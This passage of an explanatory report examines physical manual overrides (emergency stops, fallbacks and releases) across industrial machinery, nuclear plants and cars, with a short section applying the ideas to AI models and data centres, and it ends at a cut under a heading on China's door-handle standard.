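# Mandatory Physical Overrides for Software-Controlled and AI-Controlled Systems

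## What a manual override is and how it reaches the machine

A manual override is a control that lets a person stop a software-run system, take over from it or get out of it. Examples are the red button on a factory press and the brake pedal in a car that steers itself. Laws and technical standards require such controls on many machines, and legislators now want to know whether similar rules could work for artificial intelligence. Much depends on how the control is connected to the part that moves. There are two basic designs, and car doors use both.

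In an older car, the inside handle pulls a cable that opens the latch. The hand supplies all the force, so the door opens even with a flat battery. In many newer cars, the handle only closes a switch. A computer reads the switch and runs checks, for instance on whether the car is moving. If the checks pass, it powers a small motor that releases the latch, so the handle can't open the door without electricity.

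The front doors of Tesla's 2022 Model 3 open with an electric button, backed up by a mechanical lever in front of the window switches. The rear doors have no mechanical release, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), in which the US road-safety regulator closed a petition about the car. The petition, which the regulator denied in July 2026, followed a frontal collision in which the car lost power and the electric door mechanism stopped working. The federal standard for door latches is meant to stop people being thrown out in a crash, and it doesn't specify where an emergency release must sit or how a maker must label it. The agency has agreed to begin work on a new rule, while China's new mandatory door-handle standard already requires a mechanical release.

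It is hard to establish how often people get trapped. NHTSA found a single complaint about the 2022 Model 3 in its databases. Scientific American's *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* cites a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation that found at least 15 deaths in crashes where a Tesla's doors would not open. The Bloomberg count covers far more than one model year, and it does not show how many of those who died would have lived had the doors worked.

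### Stop, take over, release

An override can do three different jobs, and each has its own kind of control.

An emergency stop halts hazardous motion or energy. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override every other function in every operating mode. No start command may work on the stopped operations until a person resets the device, and the reset itself must not start the machine. The standard also forbids designers from using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards.

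A manual fallback is a way to keep the system running by hand when its software is off or not trusted. For example, a waterworks operator can turn a valve wheel after the control system has stopped working. A manual release mechanically frees a person or part, as the lever on the Model 3's front doors does.

A rule has to specify what a manual override must do. If it required only "a manual override", a car manufacturer could comply by pointing to the brake pedal. A control that does one job may be useless for another, or even interfere with it. If an emergency stop halts a press on a worker's arm, the worker is still trapped, which is why ISO requires that the stop must not impair the release of trapped persons. In the Model 3 collision, the same loss of power that left the car's machinery harmless also disabled the door opener.

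### From the hand to the actuator

The actuator is the part that does the physical work, such as a motor, valve or latch. A hardwired control acts on it through wires, relays, valves or linkages, with no programmable computer in between. On a typical press, current flowing through two electrical contacts holds closed a contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the motor. When the operator hits the red button, its stem pushes the contacts apart and the current stops. A spring then opens the contactor, the motor loses power, and a brake that electricity had been holding off clamps shut. A cut wire interrupts the same current, so it also stops the press.

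If the stop is on a touchscreen instead, the operator taps a red icon, a program in the panel registers the touch, and the panel sends a message over the plant network. The main controller, usually an industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), reads the message on its next pass through its program. It checks the message against the conditions the programmer wrote and then switches off an output. The motor drive, which runs its own software, slows the motor. This control is software-mediated, meaning it acts only if a program reads the command and carries it out.

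In the mixed design, the red button's contacts open as before, but the wire from them ends at an input module, which turns "open" into data. A controller reads the data and its program switches off the contactor. American rules have allowed this since 2002, when the National Fire Protection Association changed NFPA 79, its electrical standard for industrial machinery. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) explains that the change admitted safety-rated PLCs and let designers put an emergency stop on a safety bus, a data line that safety devices share. Nobody can tell by looking at a red button whether it works through software, so an assessor has to follow the circuit diagram from the button to the last component that removes power.

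There were good reasons for the change. A safety-rated controller duplicates its processing and checks itself for faults, which an ordinary PLC does not. Control Design's *NFPA 79*, drawing on the equipment maker Rockwell, also lists simpler and cheaper wiring, quicker troubleshooting and fewer points of failure. Control Design's *Mix-and-match machine safety* adds that such systems are much harder to bypass than electromechanical ones, a serious advantage given that a worker can defeat a simple relay circuit with a short piece of wire. Both articles come from the trade press and favour the new equipment. They also count it a benefit that an engineer can alter the safety logic on a laptop and upload it, but the same upload can change what the red button does without changing how it looks.

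The shift to programmable controls extends well beyond factories with new production lines. *Programmable Electronic and Hardwired Emergency Shutdown Systems* (Sammarco, 2007) describes this shift in mining machinery, where emergency shutdowns had traditionally been simple hardwired circuits. *Insights on ISO 13849-1* (Main and Hayes, 2014) reports that PLCs had largely replaced relays in machine controls, and warns that when these more complex controls fail, machines can move unexpectedly or not stop.

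| Path | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired | Few parts, no program; a broken wire can stop the machine | Contacts weld together, a linkage seizes, someone bridges the button | Often not until a test or an emergency |
| Software-mediated | Cheap, works at a distance, easy to change | A program hangs, the network drops out, a condition in the code blocks the command | The screen may acknowledge the tap while the machine runs on |
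| Mixed (button read by a program) | Less wiring, automatic self-checks, harder to bypass | Worn contacts as in a hardwired stop, and also an error or a bad change in the program | Self-checks report many broken parts; a wrong program can pass them |

A PC's power button combines two of these paths. Under the UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification*, an industry standard for power management in computers, a short press is a request that sets a status bit and alerts the operating system, which puts the machine to sleep or shuts it down according to its settings. If the operating system has frozen, the request has no effect. Holding the button for about four seconds triggers a separate hardware event that switches the computer off without involving any software.

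The specification recommends this hardware path but does not require it. The hold time can also be configurable. Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage* describes a chipset that allows settings between 4 and 14 seconds.

### The safe state

A system's safe state is the condition in which it does the least harm once its normal control is removed. For a press, this means stopped with the energy off. That makes the operator's decision easy, and ISO requires the designer to ensure that a person can hit the button without first considering what will follow.

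Such a button could not work on an airliner at cruising altitude, because the nearest safe state is on the ground, perhaps an hour away, and a person or an automated system has to fly the plane there. An override on an aircraft therefore has to hand control to the pilot. The ISO standard allows for such cases by exempting machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Even in a workshop, stopping a machine safely can take more than cutting the power. Some machine tools hold the workpiece with a magnetic chuck, and if the stop cuts the current to the magnet, the heavy workpiece comes loose while still spinning. The ISO standard notes that chucks and brakes may need to keep working after the stop, and that some machines need a particular rate of deceleration or a set shutdown sequence.

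Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault takes it to its safe state without anyone's help, as happens with the spring in the press's contactor. They call it fail-operational if it keeps working after the fault. An aircraft's flight controls must be fail-operational, at least until landing, and this costs far more because it requires another working means of control with its own power supply. If a drafter writes "the system shall fail safely" without saying which of the two is meant, the manufacturer decides whether to provide the more expensive one.

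The safe state of a car door changes, because it should stay latched on the motorway but open after a crash. A latch that released whenever the power failed would let people out after a crash, but it could also open the door while the car was moving. A mechanical release avoids this problem because the door stays shut until a person chooses to open it.

### Independence and common-cause failure

An override is independent if whatever disables the main controller does not also disable the override. The usual threat to independence is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables two supposedly separate protections. For example, a second electric button on the Model 3's rear doors would not protect against battery failure if it ran on the same battery. CBT News' *NHTSA opens probe into Tesla Model Y door handle failures* reports on another investigation involving the battery.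 Trouble with the Model Y's low-voltage battery can disable the electronic handles, and the doors have no manual release on the outside for a parent or rescuer to use.

Software adds a less visible kind of shared cause. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so the same unusual input can make both fail at once, whereas two identical pumps seldom wear out on the same day. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff in reviewing digital controls at nuclear plants, names identical software as one source of vulnerability. It also lists identical designs and unnoticed dependencies, especially where systems share networks, controllers, power supplies or display screens. Before plant engineers estimate what share of failures will have a common cause, they need to list what the systems have in common, which takes no arithmetic.

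A manual control can be independent of a digital system without being hardwired. The nuclear regulator's policy calls for main control room displays and controls that are independent of the digital system and diverse from it, meaning different enough that the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Operators can use them to start the most important safety functions by hand. The guidance explicitly allows controls that are not hardwired, and it lets an applicant propose another approach that is equally safe. A separate digital system of a different design could qualify. A hardwired button is not independent if it draws its current from the main controller's power supply, because losing that supply disables both.

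A hardwired override is easier to verify than one that depends on software, because an assessor can check a dozen relays far more completely than a program. In 1973 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* advised that manual initiation should depend on a minimum of equipment. Many reactor designers also add a second system because software is harder to check. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a diverse actuation system often backs up digital reactor protection where common-cause failures could have unacceptable consequences.

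A common cause can also trigger a protection when nobody has asked for it. An unwanted stop interrupts a press's production, but an unwanted disconnection of an aircraft's controls could be much more serious. A drafter therefore has to consider both the protection failing to act and the protection acting when it shouldn't.

### Proof tests

Most overrides go unused for months or years, and a fault in one can stay hidden all that time. If a relay sticks in the closed position, for example, the machine runs normally but the stop no longer works. A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal such faults. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance for inspectors published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the chance that an undetected dangerous fault is present keeps growing until a test finds the fault and someone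 repairs it. The protection an override provides therefore depends partly on how often it is tested.

Tests do not catch every fault. A full test of an explosion-suppression canister would use up the canister. Other parts are out of reach while the plant is running, or testing them would expose workers to pressure or toxic material. Some test methods are also too narrow. For example, briefly pressing the power button on a working PC does not show whether holding it for four seconds would turn off a frozen one.

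Software errors are even harder to find with a proof test, because the test is designed to find parts that have failed since the last one, and a programming error has been there from the start. Passing a proof test every year is therefore good evidence that a relay works, but much weaker evidence that a program does. The NRC guidance accepts that nobody can fully test a digital control system unless its design is relatively simple.

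### AI models, agents and data centres

Four terms are enough to apply these ideas to AI. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training and stored as ordinary files. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment system, so that it can take a series of actions by itself. A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power, cooling and network connections they need. Most large models run in data centres, often far from the people who use them.

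A "stop" button in an agent's window normally works through software. The remote hardware consists of chips, power feeds and network cables. Because the model's weights are files, another copy may be running elsewhere.

### What a drafter or assessor has to settle

The same questions apply to a press, a car door and a data centre, and the order matters, since each answer narrows the next.

1. What harm should the override prevent, and to whom? The American latch standard addresses ejection, so it offered nothing to a petitioner worried about entrapment.
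2. What is the safe state? If it changes with circumstances, the rule has to say what changes it.
3. Which job must the control do: stop, take over or release? Where a system needs more than one, the rule should say which wins when they conflict.
4. Which path does the command take? The manufacturer should be able to list every component, program and power supply between the hand and the actuator, and mark those that the main controller also uses.
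5. Who acts, from where, and in what time? A four-second hold is fine for a frozen PC and hopeless for a press. An unlabelled lever may serve an owner who has read the manual and fail a passenger who has not.
6. How will someone test the override, how often, and which faults would the test miss?

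## Industrial plants: making the stop independent of the software

Industrial rules differ on how independent of software a stop must be. On a factory machine, software may carry the stop command if the control system is reliable enough. In a chemical plant, the default is a manual shutdown that bypasses the safety computer. American nuclear reactors must have control-room switches that a software fault in the protection system is unlikely to disable. Roughly, the rules are stricter where a failed stop could hurt more people.

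### Machines: a backup to the guard

ISO 13850 doesn't allow an emergency stop to replace a guard, because the stop helps only if somebody sees the danger, reaches the button and presses it in time. A guard protects workers even when they haven't noticed anything wrong. The 2015 edition of the standard is still current, and ISO opened a periodic review of it in October 2025.

The red button also gives little protection to a fitter working inside the machine. ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. A colleague who can't see the fitter may reset the button and press start. The fitter needs an isolator, a switch that cuts off the energy and can be padlocked.

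On a long production line, each emergency stop button may stop only one stretch, known as its span of control, so a worker who hits the nearest button can stop the wrong stretch. The simplest check is to press every button in turn and watch what keeps moving. An assessor should also look for a standard for the specific type of machine, which takes precedence over ISO 13850 where the two differ.

### Three ways of stopping

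IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's electrical standard for machines, covers how to cut a machine's power and defines three stop categories (IEC, 2016). In July 2026 the IEC still listed that edition, with a 2021 amendment (IEC, 2026).

| Category | What happens | Example | How it fails, and how the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off at once | A conveyor whose motor contactor opens | The contactor welds shut and the belt runs on; a worn brake shows as a longer stopping distance |
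| 1 | The drive brakes the machine under power, then the power goes off | A robot arm, or a lathe with a heavy spindle | The drive ignores the command, and the machine runs on until something else cuts the power |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | A vertical axis that holds its load while a worker measures the part | A drive fault moves an axis that looked parked; monitoring should catch it |

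An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. The IRC5 robot controller offers both. According to its manual, ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a category 0 stop removes power from the drives immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm and the power goes off about one second later. Category 0 needs the fewest working parts, but a heavy spindle without power may coast for a minute when its drive could have braked it in seconds.

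During that second the stop depends on the drive and its software. Designers can limit this dependence with a timer outside the drive that opens the contactor after one second, whether or not the arm has slowed. If the drive fails to act on the braking command, the arm travels further than it should but still loses power. An assessor can test this by disabling the braking command and timing how long the contactor takes to open after the button press.

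The IEC allows an exception for machines that would become more dangerous without power. They may stay powered after a controlled stop if something monitors the standstill. If the machine moves, the power must go off without creating a hazardous situation. This last condition is hard to meet for balancing robots, because cutting their power creates a hazard.

### When a program may carry the command

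The 1997 edition of NFPA 79 still required hardwired electromechanical parts for category 0 emergency stops, according to Control Design's *There's safety in machines*. The 2002 edition allowed safety-rated controllers and category 1 emergency stops, according to Automation World.

International standards now also allow everything between the button's contacts and the motor to be electronic and partly programmed, if the control system is as reliable as the risk assessment requires. IEC accepts electronic removal of power, in which the drive stays connected to its supply but can no longer produce torque. ISO refers designers to two further standards for the reliability of the control system, and one of them, IEC 62061, expressly covers programmable electronics.

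The button remains mechanical and has its own standard. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026) revised that standard in February, and it covers emergency stop devices with a mechanical latch. A red icon on a touchscreen does not qualify because it has no latch.

Emergency switching off has a stricter rule because its main purpose is to protect people from electric shock. IEC requires electromechanical devices that cut the incoming supply. A drive that has lost its torque may still have live terminals, which could shock anyone who touches them.

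Hardwired parts also have advantages that can be overlooked in the move to programmable controls. A 2003 Control Design article describes how a safety relay's contacts move together, so that if one welds shut, the others can't return to their resting position. The relay then prevents the machine from restarting, which reveals a fault that might otherwise stay hidden. In the same article, an engineer at the packaging-machine builder Klockner Bartelt also favored staying with relays because nobody could alter them from outside, whereas a programmable controller was easier to modify without permission.

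A stop command sent by radio may never arrive. IEC therefore requires automatic monitoring of the link and an automatic stop once the link has been down for a time set in the risk assessment.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, and machines placed on the market under the Directive before that date may stay on sale. Older summaries often give 14 January, the date before an official correction, as a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows.

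The Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, with much the same terms and exemptions as ISO 13850. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger or allow protective movements. For example, rollers that have caught a hand might need to open.

These provisions of the Regulation set required results but do not require hardwiring. Faults in the hardware or logic and reasonably foreseeable attacks by outsiders must not lead to hazardous situations. A loss of power or of the network connection must not prevent a stop that somebody has already commanded. Manufacturers must also enable a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. An inspector can use the log to find out whether somebody has changed what an emergency stop button does.

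The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of a self-learning machine's safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, and the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.

Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless loaders, have separate rules. The Regulation's general section on stopping does not apply to how mobile machines travel. Instead, an autonomous machine must work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, it also needs a remote supervisory function and must not be able to run while that function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position.

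The European Union allows these remote actions only when the supervisor can see the machine, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for starting a machine, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when a camera or an obstacle sensor has failed, which is when a supervisor would most want one. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the machine must still carry out its safety functions by itself. A drafter who copies the clause can close the gap by exempting the stop command from the condition.

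Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The January 2027 date has not changed, as a note for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. For up to eighteen months, an AI system that performs a safety function in a machine may therefore have to meet the general machinery requirements but not the AI-specific ones. A further amendment, *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications* (2026), was at committee stage in the European Parliament in February. It covers digital documents and common specifications, so a manufacturer should check the consolidated text again before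 relying on it.

### Process plants: a button that bypasses the safety computer

A refinery usually has one computer system to run the process and another, the safety instrumented system, to act when the process goes wrong. The safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic solver (the safety computer) and final elements, which are mostly valves. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of IEC 61511, sets the requirements for designing, operating and maintaining it.

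IEC 61511 requires a manual means of operating the final elements, such as a pushbutton, that is independent of the logic solver, unless the plant's safety requirements specification directs otherwise.

In a typical circuit, the logic solver sends current to a small solenoid valve. The solenoid valve keeps compressed air in the actuator of a large shut-off valve, and the air holds that valve open against a spring. The shutdown button is wired between the logic solver and the solenoid. When an operator presses the button, the current stops, the air escapes and the spring closes the shut-off valve. This works even if the logic solver has frozen or failed to detect a dangerous condition.

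There is a reasonable case for using the exception. If every valve on a site closes at once, pressure can build up in one vessel while another loses its cooling. A logic solver can close the valves in a safe order. Some plants could combine a button that starts an orderly shutdown through the logic solver with a separate timer that cuts the solenoid current if the shutdown hasn't finished. An assessor who finds no independent button should ask for the passage in the specification that justifies leaving it out, and the hazard analysis behind it.

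Even an independent button shares the solenoid and the valve with the automatic system. If the valve has seized after years in one position, neither can close it. Operators can check for this by moving the valve a fraction of its travel while the plant runs. This test reveals a stuck valve but doesn't prove that the valve will close tightly.

### Triton: when the safety computer is the target

In 2017 attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. They tried to install their own code, which investigators later named Triton. A self-check found a mismatch between the controllers' redundant processors and shut the process down. Nobody was hurt, and the unexplained shutdown led to the discovery of the attack.

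The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent this kind of tampering. A controller rejects new programs when the key is in the "run" position and accepts them when it is in the "program" position. Staff had left the key in "program". Leaving it there saves engineers a walk to the cabinet before each change. The plant runs the same either way, so staff notice the lapse only if they check the key or have set an alarm for it.

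The physical key also relied on the controller's software to enforce its setting. US government analysts reported that the attackers' code, once in the controller's memory, could keep accepting commands after someone turned the key back to "run".

A shutdown button wired between the logic solver and the valves would have worked regardless of the code in the controllers. But someone would still have had to realise that the plant was in danger, and attackers who control a plant's computers may also control what its screens show.

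### Nuclear plants: manual controls of a different kind

An American reactor's protection system automatically shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. US regulations apply the 1991 edition of the standard IEEE 603 to this system, which requires that control-room operators be able to start each automatic protective action by hand in each of the plant's separate sets of safety equipment. The manual controls must require few actions and, as the 1973 guidance advised, as little equipment as possible.

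A short path to the equipment is not always a different path, and in 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a policy aimed at software. The policy, known as SECY-93-087 after the staff paper behind it, has four points. According to NRC slides, an applicant must assess the design's diversity and layers of defence, then analyse each postulated common failure against the events in the plant's safety analysis. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of performing that function or another function that serves the same purpose. Under the fourth point, the control room needs independent, diverse displays and switches, which the agency's guidance still expects.

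The staff originally wanted more prescriptive wording, including a requirement for hardwired controls. The commissioners accepted such detail only as general guidance, to be applied case by case. That decision made it possible for the guidance to allow controls that are not hardwired, as it does today.

Vendors that use firmware or programmed chips instead of conventional programs are still subject to the analysis. An earlier version of the NRC review guidance counts both firmware and logic written in a hardware description language and loaded onto a chip as software. A drafter who writes "no software in the stop path" should define software at least as broadly, or a supplier may present a programmed chip as hardware.

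The policy's "2022 revision" was a proposal. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their designs, which in some cases could mean leaving out a diverse automatic backup. The staff's outline, NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs*, added this option to the existing one and kept and clarified the point on manual controls. The commissioners issued their decision, NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023), in May 2023, and the final review guidance, NRC's *SRM-S22-0076-1* (2024), followed a year later.

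The argument for the change is that a second automatic system costs money, needs maintenance and can act when nobody wants it to, which is hard to justify where the risk is already tiny. But it is difficult to show that the risk is tiny, because engineers have long records of how often relays stick and no comparable way to count the undiscovered mistakes in a new program. Keeping the manual controls is a reasonable precaution in case the estimate is wrong, at least where operators have time to use them.

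### How much a second channel helps

Simple arithmetic with hypothetical figures shows why regulators care so much about shared causes.

Suppose a stop channel develops a dangerous hidden fault at a rate λ of 0.000001 per hour, or about once in 114 years. Technicians test it every T hours and repair whatever they find. The chance that it has failed is about λt at t hours after a test, so it climbs from zero to λT just before the next one. The average is half of that:

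one channel: λT/2

With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the result, which engineers call the average probability of failure on demand, is 0.0044. If somebody needs the stop at a random moment, it will fail about once in 230 times.

Now add a second channel that can stop the machine by itself. If the two shared nothing, both would have failed with a probability of about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year. This comes to 0.000026, or once in 39,000 times. Real channels do share things, so let β be the fraction of faults that hit both at once. Those faults behave like faults in a single channel:

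two channels: ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

| Arrangement | Tested monthly | Tested yearly | Tested every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.00037 | 0.0044 | 0.022 |
| Two channels, β = 0.1 | 0.000037 | 0.00046 | 0.0027 |
| Two channels, β = 0.01 | 0.0000038 | 0.00007 | 0.00085 |

With yearly tests and β at 0.1, shared faults account for about 95 per cent of the remaining risk. A third identical channel would lower the total risk only from 0.00046 to about 0.00044. Cutting β to 0.01, by giving the second channel its own power supply, cable route and design, lowers it to 0.00007. If β were 1, the second channel would be worthless. Separating the channels therefore matters more than duplicating them, because a second channel helps only to the extent that it can survive whatever disabled the first.

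Frequent testing can also partly substitute for a second channel. One channel tested monthly is slightly less likely to fail when needed (0.00037) than two poorly separated channels tested yearly (0.00046). But each test interrupts production and gives someone a chance to leave a switch in the wrong position.

The formula omits a good deal:

- It assumes that every test finds every fault. If a yearly test misses a tenth of them and nobody replaces the channel for ten years, the single-channel figure roughly doubles, to 0.0083.
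- It assumes a constant failure rate, which is wrong for parts that wear out, and it ignores the time a channel is out of action during testing and repair.
- It covers random faults and leaves out programming mistakes.
- It treats the emergency and the fault as unrelated, although a fire can create the need for a stop and burn through its cables.
- It leaves out deliberate attack, unwanted stops and the operator. If operators fail to press the button once in a hundred emergencies, that 0.01 swamps every two-channel figure in the table.

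Engineers choose the value of β by judgement, often with a checklist. A supplier who claims 0.01 should be able to list what the two channels share and explain why each item is harmless, because without that list there is little reason to trust the extra zero in the result.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All of this assumes that removing power makes a machine safer. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second. A category 0 stop makes it collapse, and the person it is most likely to fall on is the one who needed the stop. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, for example, the fall releases about 550 joules, as much as a 7-kilogram sledgehammer dropped from eight metres.

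Existing rules fit such a robot badly. The European Union requires that a power failure create no hazardous situation and that no moving part fall. A robot with a flat battery has trouble meeting that rule even if nobody touches the stop. ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, but a manufacturer would have a weak case for claiming that exemption for a robot with arms, because the arms can crush somebody while the legs stand still.

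Designers have several ways to stop a legged robot, each with a drawback. The robot can kneel or sit before it loses power, which is a category 1 stop, but this takes a second or more and depends on the balance software, which may be what has failed. It can freeze its arms and keep balancing under IEC's exception for machines that need power, but if the balancing then fails, there may be no safe way to cut the power. Brakes on the joints keep the legs from folding, but the rigid robot can still topple. A wheeled base that is stable without power removes the problem, but the robot can't climb stairs.

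In 2025, ISO's robotics committee was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright. Until the standard is settled, a purchaser can use a timer, as in a category 1 stop. Pressing the button commands the robot to kneel, and a separate circuit cuts the power a fixed time later, whether or not the robot has knelt. At worst the robot falls, so the purchaser can keep people out of the area it could fall into. The acceptance test should trigger the stop when the robot is least stable, in mid-stride with a full load.

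## Vehicles: stopping, taking over and getting out

A car needs all three kinds of manual override. The driver must be able to stop it and to take the steering back from an automated system, and everyone inside must be able to open a door. The rules for brakes are precise and decades old, but the only detailed rule for electronic doors dates from 2026. Some manufacturers are also building cars with no steering wheel or pedals, so people at the roadside may have no way to move one that has stopped.

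### Stopping a car that keeps accelerating

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 135 requires a foot-operated brake. UN Regulation 13-H, which covers passenger cars in Europe and many other countries, requires a brake that the driver can apply with both hands on the wheel. Both standards require a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres when the driver presses the pedal with no more than 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram object. If part of the system fails, the remaining brakes must stop the car within 168 metres from the same speed.

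In these tests the driver has taken a foot off the accelerator. In August 2009 a floor mat meant for another model trapped the accelerator pedal of a Lexus. The car sped out of control and crashed near San Diego, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family.

NHTSA had tested a Lexus ES 350 with a trapped accelerator pedal two years earlier. Many petrol cars use the partial vacuum in the engine's air intake to multiply the force of the driver's foot on the brake. With the throttle wide open, the engine produces little vacuum, and each pump of the brake pedal uses up some of what remains in the booster. After the driver pumped the brake, the Lexus needed about 670 newtons of force on the pedal instead of the usual 130, and its stopping distance rose from under 60 metres to more than 300.

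Stopping within the regulatory limit of 70 metres requires a deceleration of about 6.4 metres per second squared, while stopping within the 168-metre limit requires only about 2.4. A car that reaches 100 km/h in eight seconds accelerates at 3.5 on average. Healthy brakes can easily overcome that engine, but brakes that only just meet the 168-metre limit might not.

Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals, but many people suspected the electronic throttle. NHTSA asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of software and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous high-speed acceleration drivers had described. They did find that two precise faults in the pedal sensors could together open the throttle without triggering a warning, and cautioned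 that failing to find a cause did not prove that none existed. NHTSA also read the crash recorders of 58 cars whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration. More than half showed no braking, which suggests that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

A brake-throttle override deals with a trapped accelerator pedal. When both pedals are down, the engine computer ignores the accelerator and closes the throttle. In April 2012 NHTSA proposed to require this on light vehicles with electronic throttles and to test it by measuring a car's stopping distance with the accelerator held down. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2019, when manufacturers were already fitting such systems voluntarily. Buyers generally get the function, but no federal test checks whether it works or whether a later software update has changed it.

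The override also depends on software, so the fault it is meant to correct may disable it too. In a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a fatal Camry crash, Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified that the failure of a single task in the engine computer could leave the throttle open. He said that Toyota had put its later brake override in the same task. The jury found Toyota liable. Barr's evidence showed a possible cause without proving that it caused that crash, but an assessor should still ask which processor and program run the override.

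A brake override doesn't help a driver who mistakenly presses only the accelerator. In March 2026 NHTSA denied a petition arguing that Tesla's controls condition drivers to make this mistake (EVXL, *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect*, 2026). The decision did not settle a separate claim that voltage spikes could create false accelerator signals.

Switching the engine off is another way to stop, but start buttons have made it less obvious. Drivers of the 2009 Lexus had to hold the button for three seconds to shut the engine down while moving. At 160 km/h a car travels 133 metres in that time, and a frightened driver is more likely to jab the button repeatedly than to hold it. In December 2011 NHTSA proposed a standard half-second press. The proposal stalled, so drivers still have to learn their own car's method from the manual. If a very short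 press were enough, a passenger could shut the engine down by accident on a motorway.

Electric cars have no engine to switch off, and selecting neutral or holding down the parking control usually sends a request to a computer. An assessor should try each method at speed on a test track, with the accelerator held down, and record how long the drive motors take to lose torque.

### Taking back the steering

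UN Regulation 79 covers steering, including systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel. The driver must be able to override such a system at any time with a deliberate action, and the force needed must not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-litre bottle of water.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver may attend to something else. The regulation leaves the manufacturer to set how much steering force, and for how long, overrides the system. This threshold is high enough that bumping the wheel doesn't override it, and may vary with how attentive the driver appears to be. Braking harder than the system also overrides its control of speed, and the accelerator may do so within limits.

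As an exception, the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This makes sense when a driver wakes with a start and steers towards a lorry. But the system relies on its own sensors to detect the danger, and the driver may be taking over because those sensors have missed something. A drafter who allows this exception should limit how long the suppression can last and require the car to record it and alert the driver immediately.

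Regulation 157 also guards against switching the system off by accident, suggesting a double press or two simultaneous inputs. The manufacturer must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system disengages, because otherwise a driver could press "off" and leave nobody steering. The section on making sure people can use the override covers how long drivers need to get ready to take over.

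In many driver-assistance systems, turning the wheel ends the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on. Drivers who believe they have taken over completely may then be surprised when the car doesn't slow down. A rule should specify which functions each action switches off, and an assessor should test every combination.

### Steering without a column

In most cars a steel column connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. If the electric assistance fails, the driver can still steer, with more effort. A steer-by-wire car replaces the column with sensors that measure the steering wheel's angle, computers that calculate a command and motors that turn the front wheels. Another motor pushes back against the driver's hands to give a sense of the road.

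Infiniti's Q50, launched in 2013, steered electronically but kept a steering column with a clutch. If the electronics failed, the clutch closed and let the driver steer mechanically. Tesla's Cybertruck and NIO's ET9 have no such column and rely on duplicated electronics. Removing the column frees space, prevents a crash from pushing it into the driver's chest and lets the steering respond differently at different speeds.

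Older versions of Regulation 79 required a mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The current rules accept steer-by-wire if the steering remains usable after specified faults. For example, if the energy source for the steering commands fails, the car must still be able to complete at least 24 figures of eight at 10 km/h, with each loop 40 metres across. That is about six kilometres in roughly 36 minutes, enough to get off the road but not to finish a long journey.

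Duplicate parts are a reasonable replacement for the steering column only if they are independent of each other. An automated driving system can add a shared cause of failure that is easy to miss, because the driver's commands when taking over may pass through the same computer that is steering badly. A manufacturer should have to show which sensors, processors, programs and power supplies still work when that computer fails. The assessor can then disconnect them one at a time and check that the car still turns.

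### China's standard for door handles

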